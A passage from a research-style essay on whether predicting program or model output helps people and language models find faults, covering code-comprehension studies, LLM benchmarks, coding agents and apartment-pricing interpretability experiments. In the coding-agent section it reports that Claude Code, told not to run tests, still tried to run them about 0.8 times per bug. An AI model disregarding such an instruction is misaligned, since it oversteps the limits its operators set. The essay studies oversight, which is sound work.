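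The best-known shortcut in output prediction is to simulate the code line by line, which Feitelson calls interpretation. He gives the example of code that checks whether each smaller number divides the input evenly. A reader can simulate this for the number 9 without realising that the code tests whether a number is prime. If the code wrongly classed 1 as a prime, the same reader could correctly predict its output for 1 without noticing the mistake.

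Readers can also predict the output without working through the code. Feitelson notes that when loops repeat many times, it can be easier to recognise what the code does than to simulate it. He mentions bubble sort, a standard method of putting a list in order. Someone who recognises it can sort the list themselves and write down the answer without checking the lines where a bug might be.

Feitelson adds that people may miss a bug, such as a call to the wrong function, because they aren't paying attention rather than because they don't understand the code. He sees this as a problem for comprehension research, but an overseer's job includes paying attention as well as understanding.

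### Brain-imaging studies that hide the purpose of the code

Researchers can hide a program's purpose so that people cannot rely on it when reading the code. Siegmund, Kästner and colleagues did this in *Understanding Understanding Source Code with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. They scanned 17 students using fMRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, while the students worked out the output of short Java programs. One program reversed the word "Hello". The researchers named its key variable "result", so students could tell from the name that it held the answer, but not that the answer was a reversed word. The students therefore had to build up their understanding from the individual statements.

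People can evidently predict what short programs will do without clear information about what the programs are for. In an earlier pilot, 41 students tried the programs, whose purpose was hidden, and on average 90 per cent of them got a program's output right.

Siegmund and colleagues also needed a comparison task in which students looked at similar code without understanding it, so they asked them to find three syntax errors, such as mismatched quotation marks, in each program. Pilot participants said they only occasionally needed to understand the code to do this. Output prediction produced more activity than finding syntax errors in five areas on the left side of the brain that other studies link to working memory, attention and language. Peitek, Siegmund and colleagues report in *A Look into Programmers’ Heads* that repeating the experiment with 11 new participants largely confirmed this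 result.

These results show that output prediction requires more comprehension than finding syntax errors, but not that it requires more than finding bugs in general, because compilers catch syntax errors automatically and the bugs that matter to an overseer are semantic errors.

Clues about purpose make code easier to read. Peitek and colleagues mention a follow-up study in which people who could use such clues showed much less brain activity than people who had to work out the code statement by statement. But the clues can mislead. Feitelson describes a study in which he and Avidan showed people six real functions, either with their original variable names or with single letters in place of those names. For three of the functions, the original names did not make people significantly faster, and everyone who made a mistake had seen the original names.

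Hiding the names in code makes output prediction a purer test of whether readers can trace it, because they can't guess the output from what they assume the code is for. It also makes the test less like oversight, which depends on knowing what the code is meant to do.

### An experiment that asked for both answers

Wagner and Wyrich (2021), in *Code Comprehension Confounders*, came close to testing simulation and comparison in the same people. They gave 135 students two Java methods, each with documentation of what it should do, and warned them that the code might contain bugs. For each of five inputs per method, the students wrote down what the method would actually return and what it should return according to the documentation. A student who got both answers right for an input needed only to compare them to tell whether the method returned the wrong value.

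The researchers wanted to know whether intelligence and personality affect comprehension, so they added all the answers into one score. We can't tell from that total whether the students who were good at working out the actual values were also good at working out the intended ones. Scoring the two separately might not help much, because most students got nearly everything right (the average was 17.3 out of 19), which left little variation to correlate.

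The task was also easier than real bug detection because the researchers chose the inputs and the answer sheet put the actual and intended values next to each other. An overseer has to think of inputs that might reveal a fault and remember to compare the two values.

Wagner and Wyrich also had to drop one of the twenty answers from the scoring because the documentation did not make clear what the method should return. The method was 18 lines long and came from Apache Commons, a public library of Java code. If documentation can be ambiguous for a method that small, an overseer of a much larger system should expect some disagreements about what counts as a bug.

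Wagner and Wyrich found that students with higher scores for fluid intelligence (roughly, the ability to reason logically), visual perception, or speed on simple mental tasks tended to do slightly better. If general abilities like these also help people find bugs, scores on prediction and bug detection would correlate even if skill at one didn't help with the other.

It is not clear that general mental abilities help people find bugs. Wagner and Wyrich cite an experiment by Ko and Uttl in which 75 undergraduates debugged a program in an unfamiliar programming system. Neither verbal intelligence nor problem-solving ability seemed to be related to how well they did. This experiment and the earlier one used different tests and different people, so they don't directly contradict each other. A company choosing reviewers could use a correlation between prediction and bug finding without knowing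 its cause. But to claim that people find bugs because they understand the code, researchers would first have to rule out that general ability makes some people better at both.

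## Language models that predict program output and look for faults

Language models now review code as well as write it, so they already work as overseers. They are also much easier to test than programmers, because researchers can give a model thousands of programs, ask for both the output and the faults, and put each question in a new session so that one answer can't influence the next. The results show that predicting output can help a model reject faulty code if someone supplies the correct outputs for comparison. But models can also find faults in ways that may not involve prediction.

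### How the benchmarks work

In *CRUXEval*, Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) introduced the first public benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for models) for predicting what code returns. They had a language model write 102,000 short Python functions with sample inputs, and ran the functions to get the outputs. They filtered out functions that a good programmer couldn't work out mentally in a minute or so, and picked 800 of the rest, each 3 to 13 lines long.

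In the output prediction task, the model sees a function and an input and has to state the output. In the input prediction task, it sees the function and an output and has to find any input that produces that output. A computer marks the answers by running the function.

One function removes any trailing "a"s from a string and then any trailing "e"s. Given "xxxxaaee", it returns "xxxxaa", because the string doesn't end in "a" when the first step runs. GPT-4 answered "xxxx", which would be right if the steps were reversed. Overall, GPT-4 predicted 63 per cent of the outputs correctly when it answered directly and 81 per cent when it first wrote out its reasoning, which is close to tracing the program.

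CRUXEval can't test bug detection because its functions have no stated purpose, and a function without a specification has no bugs. A model taking the test is in the same position as Ana, who predicted the output of count_passes correctly but had no reason to suspect a fault.

The benchmark showed that one coding skill can improve without another. WizardCoder, a model trained further on material from OpenAI's models, scored 73 per cent on a test of writing code, against 54 per cent for the original model. It was not significantly better than the original at predicting output.

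### Scores in 2026

Recent models predict the output of short programs well. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), four models that reason at length before answering were right on 85 to 98 per cent of 427 short pieces of code.

The output of code from real software is harder to predict. Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, sorted problems into a simpler and a more complex group using nine measures, such as how deeply the loops are nested. Ten models averaged 72 per cent on output prediction in the simpler group and 36 per cent in the complex one. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro, scored 78 and 44 per cent. None of the problems from earlier benchmarks, including CRUXEval, was in the complex group.

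In *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?*, Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) went beyond outputs and asked models for parts of the trace, such as the order in which lines run or the number of times a loop repeats. Their 480 questions cover 12 large Python projects. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4, and the best answered 38 per cent correctly. Newer models may do considerably better.

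A wrong prediction doesn't always mean the model has misunderstood the code. *CodeReasoner* (2025) examined 50 failed predictions by small models. In 47 of them, the model made a mistake while working through the steps, and it misunderstood the program in only three. A person who understands a long calculation can make the same kind of mistake.

A model can also reach the right answer after tracing the program's execution incorrectly. The benchmark REval therefore has a consistency score, which *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. A model loses marks if it answers a later question correctly after failing an earlier one that leads up to it.

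### Both tasks on the same programs

Alex Gu, who led the work on CRUXEval, also led *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which tested models on both fault finding and output prediction. The study used programs that language models had written, half of them correct and half wrong but good enough to pass a weak check. In one task, a model read the specification and judged whether the program met it. In another, the model predicted the program's output on a given input without seeing the specification.

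Three of the four main models, including GPT-3.5, judged about 60 per cent of the programs correctly, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-4 judged about 80 per cent correctly.

All four models were much worse at predicting output when the faulty program returned a wrong answer. All except GPT-4 often gave the answer a correct program would have returned, sometimes more often than they gave the actual output. They weren't given the specification, so they seem to have inferred the program's purpose from the code and then predicted what a correct version would return.

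GPT-4 still did this, but less often. One faulty function is meant to check whether the brackets in a string match, but its first step returns False if the string contains any closing bracket, so it returns False for "()". GPT-4 skipped this step because the closing bracket came after the opening one, which is what a working bracket checker would test.

On inputs that make a faulty program fail, predicting the output and finding the fault are closely linked, because a reader who assumes that the code works will fail at both. Most prediction tests contain few such inputs, or have no specification for the code to violate. A test built from these inputs would probably be a better measure of the ability to find faults.

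Even so, some errors happened after the model had found the problem. One program was supposed to count consonants but ignored capital letters. GPT-4 pointed this out but assumed that the input would be in lower case and judged the program correct, a mistake that better simulation would not have prevented.

Gu and colleagues also checked whether models did better on problems they could easily solve themselves. The models predicted outputs somewhat better on these problems but were hardly any better at judging correctness. This is indirect evidence that what makes a program hard to simulate differs from what makes it hard to check.

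A direct comparison would go program by program, because averages don't show whether a model fails on the same programs in both tasks. Suppose that, out of 100 programs, a model predicts the output of 80 and finds the fault in 80. The 20 failures in each task could be on the same programs or on entirely different ones. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the other, the model would fail both on about four programs.

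Liu and colleagues compared the problems on which models predicted outputs correctly with those on which they predicted inputs correctly. The two sets overlapped less as the code became more complex, so a model can succeed at one form of prediction and fail at the other on hard programs. They also took some of their problems from the projects in SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs, so that researchers can compare prediction with other programming tasks. They cite earlier work by Liu that made such comparisons, and leave the analysis of their own problems to future work.

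There is also evidence that a model can recognise faulty code and describe how it fails without identifying the fault. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) compared five models' explanations with the known bug in cases where the models had correctly judged a program to be buggy. The explanations described the symptoms correctly in 91 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the set of programs, but named the right type of bug in only 38 to 75 per cent. Some of the difference may arise because a bug can fit more than one type.

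### Choosing solutions by their predicted output

The best evidence that predicting program output helps models find faults comes from *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026). They trained models to simulate programs and then to use this skill to check their own solutions to competitive programming problems.

The researchers first recorded line-by-line traces of about 30 million functions, had another model turn them into plain-English explanations, and trained their models on the explanations. They then used reinforcement learning, giving a model +1 for each correct output prediction and −1 for each wrong one. Training on the explanations alone raised one small model's CRUXEval score from 48.5 to 75.5 per cent.

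A competitive programming problem usually comes with a few public tests, each consisting of an input and the correct output. The trained model writes several solutions and predicts what each will return on these tests. The score of a solution s is

score(s) = the number of tests t for which M(s, inₜ) = outₜ

where M(s, inₜ) is the output that the model predicts for s on the test's input, and outₜ is the correct output. The solution with the highest score goes forward, and the researchers mark it using a larger set of hidden tests.

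If the model predicts accurately, count_passes would score a point on the test [40, 70, 90] but not on [70, 40, 90], where it returns 1 instead of 2.

Maimon and colleagues report in their summary that this method raised the share of correct solutions by up to 5.5 percentage points. In their detailed results, the gain over ordinary problem solving is 2 to 8 points. The method also did better than choosing the shortest answer, and only slightly worse than running the tests. A small model trained only to predict output came closer to the results of running the tests than one also trained to solve problems, which suggests that better predictions led to better choices.

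In a second experiment, the model used its predictions to repair its solutions. One problem involved typing a string and sometimes pressing backspace instead of a letter. The model's program did not handle backspace when there was no text to delete. The model predicted that the program would output "NO" where the test required "YES", traced the difference to the missing case and fixed the program. Across 282 problems, these repairs raised the share of correct solutions from 57.8 to 63.2 per cent. The model fixed 10.4 per cent of the solutions and broke 5 per cent.

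This procedure doesn't work for every model. When Maimon and colleagues tried it on two models without the extra training, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell by 5 to 20 percentage points. The models predicted outputs poorly and did not use the feedback. Training on program execution doesn't always help. In *Investigating Execution-Aware Language Models for Code Optimization* (2025), models trained on execution information produced correct programs less often when they rewrote code to run faster.

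The self-checking method provides most of what output prediction normally leaves out. The tests supply the specification and the inputs, and the scoring rule compares the predicted output with the intended one. This setup is much like the answer sheet on which Wagner and Wyrich's students wrote the actual and intended values next to each other. The experiment therefore shows that prediction can find faults when the specification, inputs and comparison are provided, but not that a good predictor can provide them itself.

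### Agents that find the faulty file without running code

Coding agents are language models that can search files, edit them and run commands. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents need to run code to repair it. Three agents tried to fix 200 bugs from SWE-bench, once while free to run the code and once after being told not to run the project's tests or scripts.

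The table shows how often an agent edited at least one of the files that needed changing.

| Agent | Bugs fixed both times: could run code | Bugs fixed both times: told not to | Bugs fixed neither time: could run code | Bugs fixed neither time: told not to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97.4% | 98.3% | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Codex | 98.6% | 95.8% | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| OpenCode | 100% | 100% | 32.6% | 54.1% |

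Claude Code and Codex found the right file about equally often with and without running code. They fixed nearly as many bugs without running it, with an average difference of 1.25 percentage points. OpenCode used a weaker model. Among the bugs it failed to fix, it found the right file more often without running code. Lin and colleagues think test output took up too much of the limited text OpenCode could process.

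Despite the ban, Claude Code tried to run tests about 0.8 times per bug, although fewer than half of these attempts produced a usable result. When the researchers blocked the commands outright on 100 bugs, it fixed 63, compared with 67 when it was free to run code.

Nobody measured whether the agents found the faults by simulating the code. They had the original bug report, which described what was going wrong, and could have used it to search for the relevant file without working out what any line does. Finding the right file is also easier than finding the right line. In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization*, Xiao, Gong and colleagues (2025) asked four models for the exact faulty lines in Java programs. The models did much worse on real projects than on small programs with planted bugs, and a bug report improved their results on the real projects.

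The experiment gives some evidence about the value of knowing a program's output. An agent that can run code can see the output instead of predicting it. If seeing the output didn't help the agents find the right file, predicting it perfectly probably wouldn't have helped much either. Tracing the code could still be useful, because it also shows how the program reached its output. The agents may have traced the code in both conditions, which would explain why running it added so little.

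The two studies are easier to reconcile if we consider who chose the tests. In the self-checking study, the tests came with the problem and had correct outputs, while the agents in the other study chose their own. When Claude Code tested a repair that turned out to be wrong, its own tests had passed at least once in 81 per cent of cases. Codex's tests had passed at least once in every such case. Knowing a test's exact output does little to reveal a fault if the test doesn't exercise it or if the agent is wrong about what the output should be.

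Models that aren't agents can also find faults without running code. In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), six commercial models located faults in novices' programs better than two established methods that rely on running tests. The result doesn't show whether the models simulated the programs or recognised common mistakes.

### Which results apply to human overseers

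Like the models, people can find a fault by predicting output only if they have an input that exposes the fault and the correct output to compare their prediction with. They also share the models' tendency to assume that code does what it appears meant to do, as the experiments with misleading variable names showed.

The size of the gains is much less likely to carry over. Maimon and colleagues used 20 solutions per problem and five predictions per test, which can mean 400 predictions for a problem with four tests, whereas a person would run the code. Models may also have seen the public bugs in SWE-bench, and their solutions, during training. Lin and colleagues found that Claude Code produced identical repairs in the two conditions only 24 per cent of the time, which is evidence against simple recitation, but memory may still have helped.

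The design of the self-checking study would be worth copying with people. Researchers can train a model to predict output and see whether that same model gets better at rejecting faulty code, which avoids the problem of general ability. A similar experiment could teach one group of programmers to trace code, give another group the same amount of different practice, and then ask both to find bugs.

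Gu and colleagues found that the faulty programs that misled one model were about as hard for the others, and that weak models wrote faulty programs as deceptive as those of stronger ones. A company that uses models as overseers would therefore have gained little protection against these faults by switching to another reviewer of similar ability. A stronger reviewer could have helped, since GPT-4 was much better than the other models at telling faulty programs from correct ones.

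## People who could predict a pricing model but missed its mistakes

People can also get better at predicting a machine-learning model without getting better at finding its faults. In four apartment-price experiments with 3,800 participants, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that seeing the workings of a simple model helped people predict its output but made them correct its worst mistake less.

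This is good evidence that making a model easier to predict doesn't make its mistakes easier to catch. It is weaker evidence about how to choose an overseer, because the researchers compared groups who saw different displays and did not check whether the best predictors within a group were also the best at correcting the model.

### The model and its flaw

The model is a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number (its coefficient) and adds up the results. The researchers fitted it to apartments on the Upper West Side of New York that sold between 2013 and 2015. The simpler of its two versions uses only the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

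price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version uses these three numbers and six more, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Both versions explain 82 per cent of the variation in prices.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions of the model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden, and gave a fifth group no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and people with hidden coefficients could still see which features the model used. Both versions gave the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for all but one of the test apartments, so differences between the groups came from how the model looked rather than what it predicted.

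A model like this goes wrong on a small apartment with too many bathrooms. The researchers invented one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model's price is

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

which participants saw as $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the same apartment would come to $816,000.

Two real sales suggest how wrong this is. A 750-square-foot, one-bedroom apartment with one bathroom sold for $849,000, while another of the same size with two bathrooms sold for $649,000. The two-feature model priced the second at $1.19 million. The invented apartment has no true price, so the size of the mistake is a matter of judgement, but few buyers would pay an extra $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment.

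### Measuring prediction and correction

The participants were Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In the first experiment they practised on ten apartments, where they saw the model's price, gave their own estimate and then learned the actual price. They went on to twelve new apartments, and did three things for each:

1. They guessed what price the model would give.
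2. They saw the model's price and rated their confidence in it.
3. They estimated what the apartment had really sold for.

The two apartments with too many bathrooms always came last, because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

Write m for the model's price, g for the participant's guess at that price, and e for the participant's own estimate of what the apartment sold for. The two main measures are

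- simulation error = |m − g|
- deviation = |m − e|

Simulation error measures forward simulation in dollars, so a low score means the person predicted the model well. Deviation is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on the apartment. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so a small deviation was usually sensible. On the three-bathroom apartment, the researchers counted a large deviation as correcting the model's mistake.

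Suppose Fay can see the model's coefficients and Gus can't. Fay uses the formula to predict that the model will give $1.5 million for the three-bathroom apartment, and then estimates that it sold for $1.45 million. Her simulation error is zero and her deviation is $50,000. Gus guesses that the model will give $1.1 million, sees that it gives $1.5 million, and estimates that the apartment sold for $1.2 million. His simulation error is $400,000 and his deviation is $300,000. Gus corrected the model's price by much more than Fay did, even though she predicted it exactly.

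Deviation has two weaknesses as a measure of correction. It ignores direction, so an estimate of $1.8 million would score the same as Gus's. It also doesn't show, as the researchers acknowledge, that the person knew why the model was wrong.

### The first two experiments

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. The second had 750 new participants and used prices divided by ten, in case New York's unusual prices had confused people. The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned tests before collecting the data.

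The table gives the size of t, which is the difference between two groups divided by its standard error. A value above about 2 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Finding | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People with two visible coefficients predicted the model better than the other groups | 12.06 | 10.41 |
| People with eight visible coefficients predicted it worse than the other groups | 7.96 | 7.23 |
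| On ordinary apartments, people with two visible coefficients and people with the hidden eight-feature model deviated about equally | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| On the three-bathroom apartment, people with visible coefficients deviated less than people with hidden ones | 2.97 | 4.16 |

(For the last finding in the first experiment, the paper gives F = 8.81, which is the square of t when there are two groups.)

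The result in the last row surprised the researchers. They had not committed to a direction in the first experiment, but they suspected that seeing the coefficients would help people catch the mistake. For the second experiment they preregistered the opposite prediction, and it held, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke.

But the effect was small. The published analysis implies that people who saw the coefficients stayed about $37,000 closer to the model's $1.5 million estimate in the first experiment, and about $7,000 closer to its $150,000 estimate in the second. Seeing the coefficients explains roughly 1 per cent of the variation in how far people strayed from the model in the first experiment, and 3 per cent in the second. Nearly all the variation was between people who saw the same display. Some of that is noise, but some may come from differences in skill, which matter when choosing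 an overseer.

For the real apartment with two bathrooms, deviation did not differ significantly between people with visible and hidden coefficients. But this apartment had a known price, so the researchers could also measure how far each estimate was from it, and people with visible coefficients had larger errors in both experiments (p < 0.001 and p = 0.008). The two measures can disagree if some estimates are above the model's price or below the real one. Error is the better measure of correction, so this result supports the finding about the invented apartment.

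People without a model came closer to the two-bathroom apartment's real price than any of the groups with one, although they did worse on ordinary apartments.

### Good predictors and visible coefficients

The comparison on the three-bathroom apartment shows what happened when people saw the model's coefficients, not whether good predictors are bad at catching mistakes. It pools the best predictors, who saw two coefficients, with the worst, who saw eight. Seeing coefficients helped people predict the two-coefficient version of the model and seems to have hindered them with the eight-coefficient version.

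*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) found that explanations of a linear model that works from the words in a text did not help people predict its output. Their predictions were only slightly better than guessing. A visible linear model is therefore easy to predict when it has two coefficients, but not necessarily when it has more.

Still, the group that best predicted what the model would do, the people who saw two coefficients, hardly corrected its mistake. In both experiments, their average estimates for the three-bathroom apartment were the closest to the model's price: $1.48 million against $1.5 million, and $146,000 against $150,000.

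### Making an estimate before seeing the model

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew that a model was involved. They then went through the apartments again with the model's prices and revised their estimates. The researchers wanted to measure weight of advice, which is how far people move towards advice they receive:

weight of advice = |e₂ − e₁| / |m − e₁|

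Here e₁ is the first estimate and e₂ is the revised one. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees the model's $1.5 million and moves to $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Someone who adopts the model's price has a weight of 1.

This time, people with visible coefficients corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment about as much as people with hidden ones (t = 0.19, p = 0.85). In an earlier version of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues wrote that people with visible coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. One possible reason is that making their own estimate first led them to look carefully at each apartment.

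That comparison is between experiments, though, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to estimate first or see the model first. The third experiment also had three practice apartments instead of ten, and people did not have to guess the model's price. Any of these changes could have contributed.

A result from the pilot for this experiment may matter more for oversight. People made a first estimate of an apartment's price, saw the model and its price, revised their estimate, and moved on to the next apartment. Those who saw a model with two visible coefficients soon made first estimates that were closer to the model's price than other people's were (t = 3.42, p < 0.001). They had probably learned the coefficients from earlier apartments and started using them to value new ones.

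This is a good way to learn about ordinary apartments, because the model is fairly accurate on them. But if learning how the model works changes an overseer's idea of the right answer, the overseer will also come to agree with the model's mistakes. Carla would have missed the bug in count_passes if she had learned what a pass count should be by watching the function run.

### Information overload and anchoring

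Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why visible coefficients made correction worse in the first two experiments but not in the third.

One possible explanation is information overload. People who could see the model's coefficients had more numbers on the screen, so they may have been less likely to notice that an apartment had three bathrooms and one bedroom. The researchers mean that the display drew attention away from the apartment, not that the calculation was too much for people's working memory. Making an estimate before seeing the model would have reduced the problem by letting people study the apartment without distraction first.

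The other is anchoring, the tendency for a person's estimate to drift towards a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, each participant's guess at the model's price stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. People who predicted the model well saw a number near $1.5 million. People with hidden coefficients guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. Their lower guess may have pulled their own estimate down. In the third experiment, people saw their own first estimate instead.

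The two explanations have different implications for choosing overseers. If anchoring is responsible, predicting the model well itself made people correct it less. If overload is responsible, the coefficients helped people predict the two-feature model and separately distracted them from the apartment, so someone who had learned to predict the model in another way might still catch its mistakes.

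People who could not see the coefficients may have had another advantage, although the researchers did not test this. Like Ben with count_passes, they could notice when the model's price was far from what they had expected. Fay had already worked out the model's price, so it did not surprise her.

### Pointing out the unusual apartments

The fourth experiment tested these explanations on 800 new people, using only the two-feature model. The researchers removed the step in which people guessed the model's price, so nobody could anchor on that guess. They showed half the participants a message in red about an apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take the combination into account. They also added a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, which the model priced at about $1.1 million. This time they measured the direction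 of each deviation as well as its size, so only estimates below the model's price counted as corrections.

| Comparison | 726 sq ft apartment: size of t | 350 sq ft apartment: size of t |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the message corrected more than people who didn't | 4.72 | 5.00 |
| Without the message, people with visible coefficients corrected less than people with hidden ones | 3.65 | 3.51 |
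| With the message, the difference between visible and hidden coefficients | 0.004 (not significant) | 1.64 (not significant) |

Without the message, people who saw coefficients still corrected the model less, even though they had made no guess to anchor on. So anchoring on the guess can't fully explain the effect, and the effect can occur without good prediction. Anchoring may still have added to it in the first two experiments. Everyone in the fourth experiment also saw the model's price, which could have pulled up estimates in all the groups.

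The message's effect fits the overload explanation, since people who miss an odd layout should benefit when someone points it out. However, no preregistered test directly compares the gap with the message to the gap without it. If the estimates were about equally noisy in both cases, the gap shrank by about 2.6 standard errors for the larger apartment but only 1.3 for the smaller one. The message clearly helped people correct the model, but for the smaller apartment, it is less certain that it helped people with visible coefficients more than the others.

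The message also gave people part of what an overseer has to work out, namely which apartments to worry about and why. Such a warning would probably have helped them regardless of why they had accepted the model's price.

Other evidence supports the idea that attention matters. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that people were less likely to accept an AI's mistake when the explanation made it easier to see, for instance by highlighting where the AI had crossed a wall.

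### Doubts about overload

Seeing too many numbers may not be why people missed the model's mistakes. If it were, people who saw eight coefficients should have stayed closest to the model's price. In the first two experiments, people who saw two coefficients stayed closest, although the difference between two and eight may be due to chance. Two coefficients and a constant are also not much to take in, especially after ten practice apartments. The researchers did not track where people looked, so they have no direct evidence that people overlooked the extra bathrooms.

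The instructions may also have contributed, because they told participants who saw two coefficients that "Each bathroom is worth $350,000". The researchers meant this as a description of the model, but a participant who knows little about New York property could reasonably take it as a fact about the market. $1.5 million would then look like a fair price for a three-bathroom apartment. Similarly, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared four types of explanation and found that people drew the most unsupported conclusions from the types they understood best.

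Greater trust in the model is another possible explanation, but the evidence is mixed. In the first experiment, people with two visible coefficients reported slightly more confidence in the model than people with the hidden eight-feature version, but they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments. In the second, the difference in confidence was not significant. In the third, people with visible coefficients gave the model more weight on ordinary apartments. The average weight of advice was 0.64 for both visible versions and 0.55 for the hidden two-feature model.

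Some kinds of information about a model seem to help people correct it. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, people predicted demand for products with the help of an algorithm. Telling them which features the algorithm used helped them judge how to depart from its advice, and reduced their prediction error by 25 per cent. This is consistent with the apartment experiments, where everyone could see which features the model used, and the harm seems to have come from also showing people the coefficients.

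### When disagreement is only distrust

A person who distrusts every model would deviate a lot from the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment, even without noticing anything odd about the apartment. To show that someone can catch mistakes, a test must also check that they follow the model when it is right.

In an art task from *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), participants received correct AI advice on 19 questions and misleading advice on five. Those who did better with the misleading advice tended to do worse with the correct advice (a rank correlation of −0.42). If an employer had tested them only on the misleading questions, some top scorers would have been people who ignored good advice as well as bad.

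Displays can also change how often people follow a model without making them better at judging it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared increasingly detailed presentations of AI advice. The share of sensible decisions to follow or reject the advice rose from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent, but people did not get better at telling correct advice from incorrect. The share rose only because they followed the AI more often and it was right 75 per cent of the time.

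The apartment experiments hold up fairly well against this objection. In the first two, people who could see the model's coefficients did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, so their smaller deviation from its prediction on the three-bathroom one doesn't seem to reflect a general habit of agreeing. To run the same check on individuals, one would subtract each person's usual deviation from their deviation on the unusual apartment.

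### Comparing the two skills person by person

The differences between groups don't show how prediction and correction are related among individuals. The following invented results for the three-bathroom apartment are for Fay, Gus and two other participants.

| Participant | Coefficients | Simulation error | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | Visible | $0 | $50,000 |
| Hana | Visible | $100,000 | $0 |
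| Gus | Hidden | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| Ivan | Hidden | $500,000 | $100,000 |

On average, the two people who could see the coefficients predicted the model better and corrected it less, as in the real experiments. But within each pair that had the same display, the better predictor corrected the model more. A company that gave all its reviewers the same display would benefit from choosing the better predictors, even though the group averages seem to suggest the opposite.

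The first two experiments measured both skills in the same people, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have made the data and code public. Anyone could calculate the correlation between the two skills within each group, but no one seems to have published it. In the first experiment, 248 people saw a model with two visible coefficients, a large enough group to detect a correlation of about 0.12.

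The result would still be hard to interpret, for two reasons. Each person's guess at the model's price was on the screen when they made their own estimate, so good predictors may have corrected less because of the layout of the screen. And one or two unusual apartments give only a rough measure of a person's ability to catch mistakes. Unreliable measures make a correlation look weaker than it is:

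observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure. If the reliability is 0.8 for prediction, measured on the ten ordinary apartments, but only 0.3 for correction, measured on the unusual apartment, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.24.

A related study suggests that the choice of test cases matters a great deal. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 people on Mechanical Turk explanations of pairs of models that priced Airbnb listings, and asked which model would be more accurate. The researchers estimated an ability score for each person and an easiness score for each listing. Differences in easiness between listings mattered more than differences in ability between people. If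 unusual apartments vary as much, the results of a test that uses only one may depend more on which apartment was chosen than on the ability of the people tested.

Dinu and colleagues also found no sign that the number of features in an explanation affected people's ability to choose the better model. They see this as a reason to doubt that a model that is easy to predict is also easy to judge. But they did not ask anyone to predict a model's output, so they could not directly compare people's ability to predict a model with their ability to judge it.

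*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), a small pilot study, came closer. The researchers gave 42 people a model they had trained to predict bike rentals. It had too little training data, so it learned implausible patterns, such as more rentals in high winds. Participants practised with the model and then answered eight questions about how it behaved and eight about where it went wrong.

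Participants correctly answered about 48 per cent of the questions about the model's behaviour (guessing would give 20 per cent) and about 33 per cent of the questions about its errors (guessing would give 17 per cent). So they found it harder to identify the model's errors than to say what it did. Kruschel and colleagues reported averages for each group, but not whether the same people did well on both kinds of question. With 42 participants, a correlation between the two scores would have to reach about 0.3 to be statistically significant.

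Unlike the people who accepted $1.5 million for the three-bathroom apartment, these participants did better than their model, with an average error of 99 rentals compared with its 121. They had several advantages. The researchers had told them that the model was imperfect, half of the practice examples were ones it got badly wrong, and most people have some idea of when others like to cycle. Kruschel and colleagues point out that the participants may have relied on that common sense more than on anything they had learned about the model.

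The participants in the apartment experiments were not property experts, and an estate agent might have rejected the $1.5 million price at once, with or without the coefficients. No one asked the participants to look for flaws in the model. The researchers did look for flaws, and the visible coefficients helped them. They saw that the model valued extra bathrooms far too highly, and they used this to design the apartments on which participants missed the model's mistakes.

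## Explanations that help people predict a model and explanations that help them debug it

The visible coefficients in the apartment experiments are one of many kinds of explanation. Researchers often compare explanations by testing which one best helps people predict a model's output. For oversight, an explanation also has to help people find the model's faults. Few studies test the same explanations on both tasks, but those that do suggest that the best explanation for one can be nearly useless for the other.

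### How SimEvals works

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, wanted a cheap way to decide which explanations are worth testing on people. Their method, SimEvals, replaces the participants with a machine-learning model, which they call an agent. They applied it to three uses:

- forward simulation: what will the model's output be for this input?
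- counterfactual reasoning: would the output go up if one feature of the input went up?
- data bugs: did the model's training data contain a systematic error?

The procedure has three steps:

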